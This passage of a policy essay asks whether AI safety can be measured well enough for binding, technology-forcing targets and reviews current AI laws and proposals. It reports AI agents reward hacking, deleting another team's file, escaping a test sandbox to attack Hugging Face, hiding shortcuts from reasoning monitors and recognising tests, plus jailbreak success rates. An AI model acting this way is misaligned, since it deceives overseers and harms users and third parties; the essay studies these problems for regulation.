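A few cases can still disprove a claim that a condition is always necessary or always sufficient. The ozone treaty shows that a rule can succeed without independent suppliers, and the zero-emission mandate shows that a measurable target and a working prototype are not enough to meet a deadline. To show that credible deadlines generally work, researchers would need many more cases, and would have to judge how credible each deadline was by what firms believed before they knew whether the government would keep it.

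## Can AI safety be measured well enough to set a binding target?

A binding safety target for AI would need a number that a regulator can check. Coglianese and Crum doubt that anyone can supply one for general-purpose models, because the models differ too much in design and use for a uniform test. Since their 2025 paper, companies and government institutes have published results for many models on the same tests, so we can now check how far the objection holds.

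### What the tailpipe limits had

The 1970 tailpipe limits were set in an agreed unit, grams of pollutant per mile. Any competent laboratory could put a car through the same driving cycle and get roughly the same reading. Scientists also knew that carbon monoxide is poisonous and that the other two pollutants, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, help form smog. The harm roughly added up across cars, so cutting every car's emissions by 90 percent would cut the total from the same amount of driving by 90 percent.

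The emissions limits were imperfect. The 90 percent figure was partly political, and experts disagreed over how quickly catalytic converters would wear out. A measure of AI safety could have similar faults and still be useful, as long as developers who improve their scores usually make their models safer.

| | Agreed quantity | Repeatable test | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailpipe pollution | Grams per mile | Yes | Well established |
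| Resistance to misuse | Successful attacks per attempt | Only with a fixed set of attacks | Plausible, but ignores severity |
| Cheating on tasks | Share of runs, with no settled definition | Yes, within one set of scenarios | Uncertain |
| Security of model weights | None | No | Fairly strong |
| Probability of catastrophe | Yes, in principle | No | Direct |

### Resistance to misuse

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and add filters to catch what gets through. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It reports the chance that a single attempt to break these safeguards succeeds. The chance was 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent with Google's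 Gemini 4 Neon.

These figures look low, but an attacker can keep trying. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1.4 percent chance of success, 50 attempts give a 51 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers probably do better, because they learn from each failure. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

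The result also depends on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. Only 1,179 participants broke a model. Gray Swan (2025) reported a 3.4 percent success rate for an earlier contest in spring 2025, and The Decoder reported that every system in it failed under attack. The drop from 3.4 to 2.8 percent is not good evidence of progress, because the two contests had different models and participants.

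A regulator could make the test repeatable by fixing the set of attacks, but developers could then train their models against those specific attacks. Using new attacks each year would keep the test realistic but make results hard to compare from year to year.

The rate of successful attacks is plausibly but loosely linked to harm. A successful attack means the model produced something it should have refused, but that output may not help anyone build a weapon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the severity of successful attacks as well as how often they happen, which is a better guide to harm. A limit would also need some check on usefulness, since a model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score.

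### Cheating on tasks

AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, sometimes pass the check on their work without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios. The average share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That spread is wide enough that a limit could separate products. Under a 10 percent limit, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1 percent) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0 percent) would pass, while the older Claude Opus 5 (14.1 percent) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) would fail.

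That limit would not be technology-forcing, because several companies already meet it. A limit of 0.1 percent would be, since none of the 20 models reached it. For limits in between, the margin of error can make it unclear whether some models comply. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but its plausible range runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so this test can't show whether it would meet a limit of 5 percent.

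### Would the ranking survive other scenarios?

The gap between the best and worst models is probably too large to disappear in another test, but the order near the top looks like it could change. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a different, unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, though it describes these results as very tentative.

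A low rate of ordinary cheating may also be a poor guide to more dangerous behaviour. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, simulated cybersecurity tests to see whether models would attack targets outside the exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. However, AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra, the later version that came first in Gray Swan's ranking, may also behave better.

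The wording of the instructions also matters a great deal. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks. Stricter instructions, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter wording.

Whether a behaviour counts as cheating can depend on how the prompt is worded. In Hoang (2026), *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, the prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess", and GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled this out, the model used one in none of five games. The first prompt may have tested how the model read an ambiguous phrase more than whether it would cheat.

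Estimates from different evaluators are therefore hard to compare. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs under ordinary instructions, and contrasts this with 0.3 percent in an earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency. But NIST's figure was a share of all runs, and the two studies used different models and tasks. NIST warns that its figures reflect what its tool detected, not an absolute rate. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the records can miss cases.

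Nearly all these tests also examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate cheat and have the work accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. A model could therefore meet a limit in a single-agent test and far exceed it when working in a team.

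None of this rules out a limit, since a tailpipe reading also applies only to the driving cycle used in the test. But most driving is fairly similar, so one cycle can represent much of it, while nobody has shown that any set of 25 tasks is typical of what people ask agents to do.

### Does cheating predict serious harm?

A car that emits half as much does about half the damage. But the harm from an AI agent's cheating isn't proportional to how often it cheats, because one agent may cut corners constantly with trivial results while another does so once and causes a disaster. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated about 79 percent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe. The complaints are unverified, and the people who post them are not a random sample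 of users.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Faisal. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. So the same tendency that leads an agent to cheat on a coding task can, with enough skill and access, lead to a real attack. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

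It is less clear whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes dangerous in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained openly available models on tasks where they could cheat, and the models consistently learned to do so. On some tests this led to extreme misbehaviour unrelated to the original tasks, but not consistently. The cheating rate is worth limiting because users want the work done properly, but the case for using it as a stand-in for catastrophic risk is much weaker.

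### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The link between theft and harm is therefore fairly strong, although it depends on what the thief wants and does not apply to developers that publish their weights.

There is no standard score for how secure a company's model weights are. A 2024 report from the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security, defined by the attackers each level should keep out, from amateurs to the most capable governments. The scale is sensible, but it is hard to test whether a company has reached the upper levels. A regulator could hire experts to attempt a break-in, but a failed attempt would show only that one team could not succeed in the time it had. A lack of recorded thefts would not prove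 that the weights are secure either, because the company may not have detected a theft.

The attackers also keep improving. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models broke into it. A company that left its defences unchanged could therefore become less secure every few months, whereas new technology didn't make a car that met the 1970 limits pollute more.

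### Probability of catastrophe

A limit on the probability of a serious accident would at least address what worries people most. Nuclear power regulators use estimated accident frequencies, which they can base partly on long failure records for pumps, valves and other components, but AI developers have no comparable records.

Developers instead write structured arguments. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic relied partly on claims that a model was bad at complex deception and did not consistently pursue dangerous goals. It also listed ways serious harm could still occur, including a model quietly doing poor work on safety research, and said it lacked high confidence in its tests of some of the relevant abilities.

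An argument like this is useful to a regulator who wants to know what a company has considered, but it can't support a numerical limit. Two careful teams could accept the same evidence and produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, with no test to show which was right. A limit would also favour the company with the most optimistic estimators.

### How many clean runs would prove a model safe?

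A technology-forcing target would probably demand a very low failure rate, and low rates are expensive to demonstrate. If a model fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n runs with no failures, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

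| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Showing that a model cheats less than 0.4 percent of the time, which is half of GPT-6.2 Astra's score, takes 750 runs without cheating. If the model cheats once, the developer needs nearly 1,200 runs in total to support the same claim. Even a model with a true cheating rate of 0.1 percent, a quarter of the limit, would have only a 47 percent chance of completing 750 runs without cheating. Requiring more runs but allowing a few failures would make the test fairer but also more expensive.

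Three million runs seems feasible for short exchanges, given that Gray Swan's November contest involved 5.7 million messages, but it would be very expensive for agent tasks that take hours. A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high, since a model given ten million tasks a day would still fail about ten times a day.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and repeated runs of the same scenario don't meet either condition very well. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, 750 runs of 25 scenarios provide only 25 independent observations, and a clean record shows only that the model behaves well in at least 89 percent of scenarios like these. To learn more, the regulator would need new scenarios, which take much more work to produce than new runs.

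### When developers train on the measure

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of cheating. A regulator might want to limit how often such signs appear. Google accidentally showed why such a limit could go wrong when a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the written reasoning of a model in training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which found that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

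Over the same training run, language associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's written reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. If the signs in the solutions track the amount of cheating, a model that started with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them not mentioned in its reasoning, would have ended with 126, 46 of them unmentioned.

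This was one small training run, and it did not produce a released model. But mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Developers can also make this mistake without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8 percent of written reasoning to the training reward and went undetected for a long time.

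Some measures would avoid this problem. The penalty reduced the evidence of cheating because the model could stop mentioning cheating much more easily than it could stop cheating. A measure based on what the agent did, such as which files it changed, would be harder for the model to satisfy without behaving better.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen had to program its defeat device to detect official tests, whereas AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI has published examples of model reasoning about whether hidden tests will check the model's answer and whether anyone will see that it broke an instruction.

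Until recently, telling models that they were being tested often had little effect on whether they cheated. In one experiment, peralice added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent, but the newer Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 percent. The experiment used a single scenario designed to tempt the model, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Still, it suggests that a good score could partly reflect a model's ability to tell when it is being tested.

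Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed, so developers take the problem seriously. Realistic test scenarios help, as do checks on ordinary use, just as road measurements exposed the gap in European fuel economy figures. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a record kept by the evaluation organisation METR, gives some reason for optimism about such checks. Five of its incidents involved an agent taking steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all of these incidents.

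### Is measurement improving?

Some of these problems are getting smaller. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into a set of programming tasks, so that software can reliably detect whether an agent has used one. This removes the need for another AI model to judge what happened, but it covers only the kinds of cheating that researchers thought to plant. AISI tests its monitor on examples of cheating that people have already found, which shows roughly how many it misses. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

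Independent results are also becoming easier to find. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own evaluations, and that Gray Swan hopes to help developers agree on common standards.

Requiring a measure might attract money to improve it. A developer whose score was close to a limit would have reason to pay for more runs, and its rivals would have reason to look for faults in the test. Something similar happened with cars. Ford and Engelhard argued over what made a converter test fair because a large market depended on the answer, and the airbag rule had to wait for a more precise test dummy.

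The same money can also pay for gaming, and it tends to go to whichever measure is in the law, even if researchers have found a better one. The firms that run the tests may also have mixed incentives. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. European carmakers gamed the laboratory test for fuel use once the limits were binding, despite long experience with measuring it.

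## Do the AI safety laws now on the books force technology?

None of the main AI safety laws in the United States or the European Union (EU) requires a developer to reach a measured level of safety. Most are management-based rules, which require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. For the most part, these rules neither force new safety techniques nor lock in old ones, because they leave the content of the plan to the developer. The exceptions are the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content and the way the American government has treated new models since June 2026.

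| Rule | Main demand | Kind of rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Management-based | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, in more detail | Management-based | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, with a yearly outside audit | Management-based | January 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks | Mostly management-based | August 2025 |
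| EU, content marking | Marks that software can detect | Performance standard without numbers | August 2026 |
| US, June 2026 order | Early government access to some models | Voluntary on paper | June 2026 |

### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer therefore chooses the test, the threshold and what happens when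 a model crosses it.

The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly makes existing practice compulsory, which is nearly the opposite of technology forcing. It may still help spread that practice to companies that had done less. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

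The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version, which the governor signed in December 2025, would also have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was closer to requiring a result, although it set no numerical limit on risk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how lawmakers then overhauled the Act to match California's more closely. The current text doesn't include the ban. The state office that administers the Act can add reporting requirements but has no clear power to set a level of safety.

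Illinois goes further on checking compliance. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether they have "substantially complied with the requirements of this Section". Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar audit proposed by OpenAI because it would test only whether a company had followed its own framework, and would not examine what the company had omitted or redacted from its reports. The Illinois audit is somewhat broader, because the same section limits redactions and bans misleading statements, and the auditor can see the unredacted documents. But the auditor can't fault a developer merely because its plan is unambitious.

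Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate those models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duty to reduce risks does, in a sense, require a result, but the Act doesn't specify how far companies must reduce them.

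A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, sort risks into tiers and decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. If the risks are not acceptable, they should not release the model. This is firmer than the American state laws, which do not require developers to make that decision. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, could in principle find a company's plan inadequate, and companies might improve their safeguards to avoid that, though they would be responding to officials' judgement rather than to a target they could test themselves against.

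### Government access before release

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models the programme covers. Under a "voluntary framework", developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

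So the benchmark determines which models the government wants to see early. It doesn't set a level of safety for those models to reach.

Events since then look less voluntary. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which ended public access to them. Lawfare reported in October that the models returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials approved a wider launch in early July. The Center for American Progress considers this a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

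The power to stop a release is a serious threat, comparable to the Clean Air Act's ban on selling uncertified cars. But carmakers knew from the 1970 Act that they had to cut carbon monoxide by 90 percent, whereas the Trump administration reportedly finished its AI framework in August 2026 and declined to publish it. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions that create major uncertainty for the industry.

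Developers may learn in private what officials want, and a company that has just lost access to its market has a strong reason to fix whatever officials object to. The secrecy is a bigger problem for everyone else. An outside company with a better safeguard for AI models can't show that it meets a standard the company has never seen. Engelhard could build a catalytic converter and testify that it met the 1975 limits because those limits were public.

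### Marking AI-generated content

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content is the closest thing to technology forcing in current AI law. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*. DLA Piper (2026) reports that when experts completed a code of practice on marking in June 2026, no single technique could meet all four requirements, at least for content that might spread online.

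The duty to mark AI content resembles the 1970 tailpipe limits in that no available technique can meet it, but it applies only as far as is technically feasible, and companies can take the cost and the state of the art into account. A company can therefore comply by showing that it has done as well as current technology allows. Carmakers in 1975 did not have that option, though they could ask for a one-year delay. The Act also sets no figure for robustness, such as the share of marks that must survive when an image is cropped or compressed.

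The code's answer is to combine techniques that already exist. For most content it expects at least two layers. One is metadata, information attached to the file about where it came from, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The other is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the content itself that software can detect. Metadata can disappear when somebody takes a screenshot, while a watermark may survive that but not heavy editing. Suppose that metadata survives in 60 percent of copies and the watermark in 80 percent, and that they fail independently:

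chance that at least one mark survives = 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92

Two mediocre marks can therefore work better together than either does alone. But the calculation overstates how well the method works, because someone who wants to hide a fake video's origin will try to remove both.

The code also comes close to naming a method. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, says that only one technology, C2PA, meets the code's description of signed metadata. Tech Policy Press writes that the code does not prescribe a single technical solution. Both can be right, since companies are free to design their own watermarks but may have only one practical choice for metadata.

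The code is voluntary, but the law firm Cobalt notes that it serves as a reference point for demonstrating compliance. A company that follows it takes less legal risk than one that tries something else. Magat warned about this effect in 1979, when firms had reason to install whatever device the regulator had in mind. Among current AI rules, this is where ossification is most likely to start. The danger is limited for now, because C2PA is a format for recording information, its members can revise it, and software that has to read marks from hundreds of companies needs some shared format anyway.

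### Has the duty produced better watermarks?

It is too early to tell. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, but older systems had until 2 December to comply. Studies of patents or of marks in use would need at least a year or two of data.

The main marking techniques predate the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Companies including Adobe and Microsoft founded the group behind C2PA in 2021, and Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023. Lawmakers were already negotiating the Act when SynthID appeared, so Google may have anticipated a rule, but there were other reasons to want to detect fakes. The duty is more likely to spread these methods than to have prompted their invention. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code also encourages organisations to develop new marking and detection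 tools, but encouragement alone does not create a market for them.

An amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026 gave older systems the extra four months and postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by sixteen months to December 2027. This shows that the EU can revise its AI rules quickly, which is some reassurance about procedural ossification, but the postponement also gives companies a reason to doubt the next deadline.

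### "State of the art" and "best practice"

The marking duty and the EU's requirements for evaluating the most capable models both refer to the state of the art. The American state laws refer instead to "industry-consensus best practices". Such standards have an advantage over a fixed number, such as the 90 percent in the American scrubber rules, because they rise as the technology improves, at least if regulators keep track of it.

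But such a clause requires no more than some developer already does. If regulators treated 0.8 percent, the best score in Gray Swan's cheating test, as the state of the art, they could push other developers towards it but could not demand 0.1 percent.

"Industry consensus" is a weaker standard still. If one developer finds an inexpensive way to halve its models' cheating rate and the others ignore it, the method is the state of the art but not the consensus. Developers could keep the standard from rising by not adopting each other's methods. The state laws also require a company only to describe its approach to incorporating these practices, so it could probably reject one and explain why.

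A state-of-the-art clause can still give a leading company a reason to innovate. As in Puller's model, a developer with an unusually good safeguard would benefit if regulators expected its rivals to match it. This incentive depends on regulators comparing companies closely. Each developer now chooses its own tests, and Khan points out that comparable reports would need a common list of contents that doesn't yet exist.

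### What the plans could lock in

The three state laws let a developer change its safety methods at any time, provided that it updates its framework and publishes the reason within 30 days. None of the laws protects a particular filter, training method or test from being replaced.

These laws are more rigid about the computing threshold and what counts toward it. All three set the threshold at 10^26 calculations. They count later training as well as the original run, but not the computing a model uses to answer questions, the same gap that OpenAI's o1-mini exposed in SB 1047. Officials in New York and Illinois will have to publish yearly reports with any recommended updates, starting in 2028 and 2029, but only legislators can change the threshold. As with SB 1047, an outdated threshold would leave some capable models outside the law, but it would not stop developers from changing their safety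 methods.

The laws also fix the form of the plan. They are designed for developers that manage risk by setting capability thresholds and adding safeguards when a model crosses them, because leading developers worked that way when legislators wrote the laws. A company with a better approach would still have to describe its thresholds. This requirement mostly adds paperwork, but it could become a barrier if auditors start to accept only the usual format. The Illinois audits have not begun, so nobody knows whether auditors will do this.

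### The case for plans and the case against

Developers know much more about their models than regulators do. Even ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an American advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise. Khan adds that there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's cyber and biological capabilities. A legislature that set a numerical target now might choose a bad one, and developers would then spend money meeting it. A written plan lets methods change without a new law and gives officials information they could use to set a target later. EPA's hearings in the 1970s similarly forced carmakers and suppliers to reveal what their devices could do.

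A developer can follow its own framework without becoming any safer. Suppose one company promises that its agents will cheat in no more than 1 percent of runs, and they cheat in 2 percent. A second company promises no more than 10 percent, and its agents cheat in 8 percent. The first has broken its framework and could face a fine in New York, while the second has complied, although its agents cheat four times as often. A careful company will therefore promise less or avoid numbers altogether. If a new model is about to miss a threshold, the developer can also loosen the threshold and publish its reasons afterwards. ARI objects that developers "can revise their own safety commitments at will".

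Publicity somewhat discourages companies from weakening their promises, because customers, journalists and employees can see when they do, and the state laws ban misleading statements about those promises. The fines add little, since a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the New York law covers and far less for the largest.

A law can require both safety plans and measured results. The 1996 US meat and poultry rules required safety plans and limited how often salmonella could turn up in samples. A federal appeals court later ruled that inspectors could not shut a plant merely for failing the salmonella test, so the limit was weaker than it looked. It still gave officials a way to see whether the plans were working, which none of the three state AI laws provides.

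## How could a technology-forcing AI safety target be written, and where might it fail?

The laws in force don't require any measured level of safety, but proposals for tougher rules multiplied in the second half of 2026. Most aim to slow, or "pace", AI development. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean or how a government would carry it out.

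A simple test of whether a proposal would force technology is how a developer could escape its restrictions. Carmakers could escape the 1970 tailpipe limits only by lobbying or by building cleaner cars. A rule that a developer satisfies by waiting, or can't satisfy at all, may still prevent harm, but it gives nobody much reason to invent a better safeguard.

### The designs on offer

The closest equivalent of the tailpipe limits is a target for a measured property of AI systems, with a deadline for meeting it. A government might, for example, set a maximum rate at which AI agents may cheat on tasks and give developers two years to comply.

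Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest limiting risk itself. Their example is a rule that companies must keep existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, below 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors. They think this would be the ideal rule if governments could carry it out well, because it would reward anything that made AI safer, including a switch to algorithms that were less efficient but less dangerous. The number is less cautious than it sounds:

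risk over a year = 1 − 0.99¹² = 11%

If four companies each ran that risk independently, the combined risk would be about 38 percent. Assessors also have no reliable way to measure such a risk, and Lifland and colleagues accept that the assessors' judgements would be subjective.

A second design sets a condition instead of a deadline. A developer may not train or release a more capable model until it shows that the model is safe enough. Often it must do this with a safety case, a structured argument that outside auditors have to accept. This could force developers to invent new safety technology if they knew what would satisfy the auditors.

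A ban is stricter. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, says the pause would last until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison.

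A developer could not end the ban or the pause by making its models safer. The bill provides no way to lift the ban, and the length of the pause depends on how fast the agency works. The bill would be technology-forcing only if the agency's rules later allowed models that passed a demanding test. The bill's definition of superintelligence is also very broad, covering systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some current models arguably do.

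Tradable permits suit AI safety less well than they suited sulphur dioxide. A ton of the gas from one power plant does roughly as much harm as a ton from another, but one company's very safe model does not cancel out another's dangerous one. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), the most developed proposal, targets computing efficiency, not safety. It also mentions a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set time. That could work for small, frequent harms, but it would give developers a reason to hide incidents, and no deposit could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

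Bornstein and Bedi describe a binding limit that seems to have driven innovation in AI. American export controls kept the best chips from Chinese developers, but one of them, DeepSeek, found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. This is a problem for plans to slow AI by rationing computing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15 percent cap on the share of computing that companies spend on improving capabilities. They estimate that it would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. But such a cap would also reward developers for learning to progress faster with less computing, so it might force the wrong technology.

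Finally, a government can offer rewards. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recommends tax credits for safety research, a discount for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government contracts, and prizes. The model for these rewards is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used a tax credit to draw drug companies towards rare diseases. Like those companies, leading AI developers have money but also have other uses for it. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time but gave it 1 or 2 percent.

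Arbel's favourite example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required belts in new cars. But in 1956 Ford had offered seat belts for $9 and gained no competitive edge. Rewards may help produce an invention, but they don't make reluctant companies adopt it. Arbel partly agrees, and argues that rewards now could lead to the methods that a later mandate would require.

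### Which of Amodei's proposals would force technology?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

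The first three would not force technology by themselves. As quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), they would require companies to assess each new frontier model, submit it to government or licensed testers, and give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Together they amount to a management-based rule with much better inspection than current laws provide. A mandatory test with no pass mark produces information that a later target would need, but a developer can comply however badly its model scores.

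The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that applying such a wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The limit would not force developers to improve safety technology, because a safe model would have to wait as long as a dangerous one. It could do so if the agency used its power to extend the wait mainly for models with poor safeguards.

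The power to stop a model is the part that could force technology. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, as well as training and use inside a company, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. He writes of blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", so a developer could resume work only by improving its safeguards. But someone would have to turn "corresponding" into a requirement that companies knew in advance. Amodei asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary, secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while methods of assessing risk are immature.

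Two of Amodei's other positions would help keep such a rule from locking in today's methods. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. The second position would ease Magat's worry that firms install whatever device the regulator recommends, because a developer that could still lose a lawsuit after meeting the standard would have some reason to keep looking for better methods.

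Congress may soon take up proposals like these. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, could pass a bill, but that the White House might not welcome it.

### A sample rule

The rule below is a hypothetical example. It limits cheating by AI agents because independent testers can already measure cheating well enough to tell many products apart. However, how often an agent cheats is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe.

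| Part | Sample provision | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
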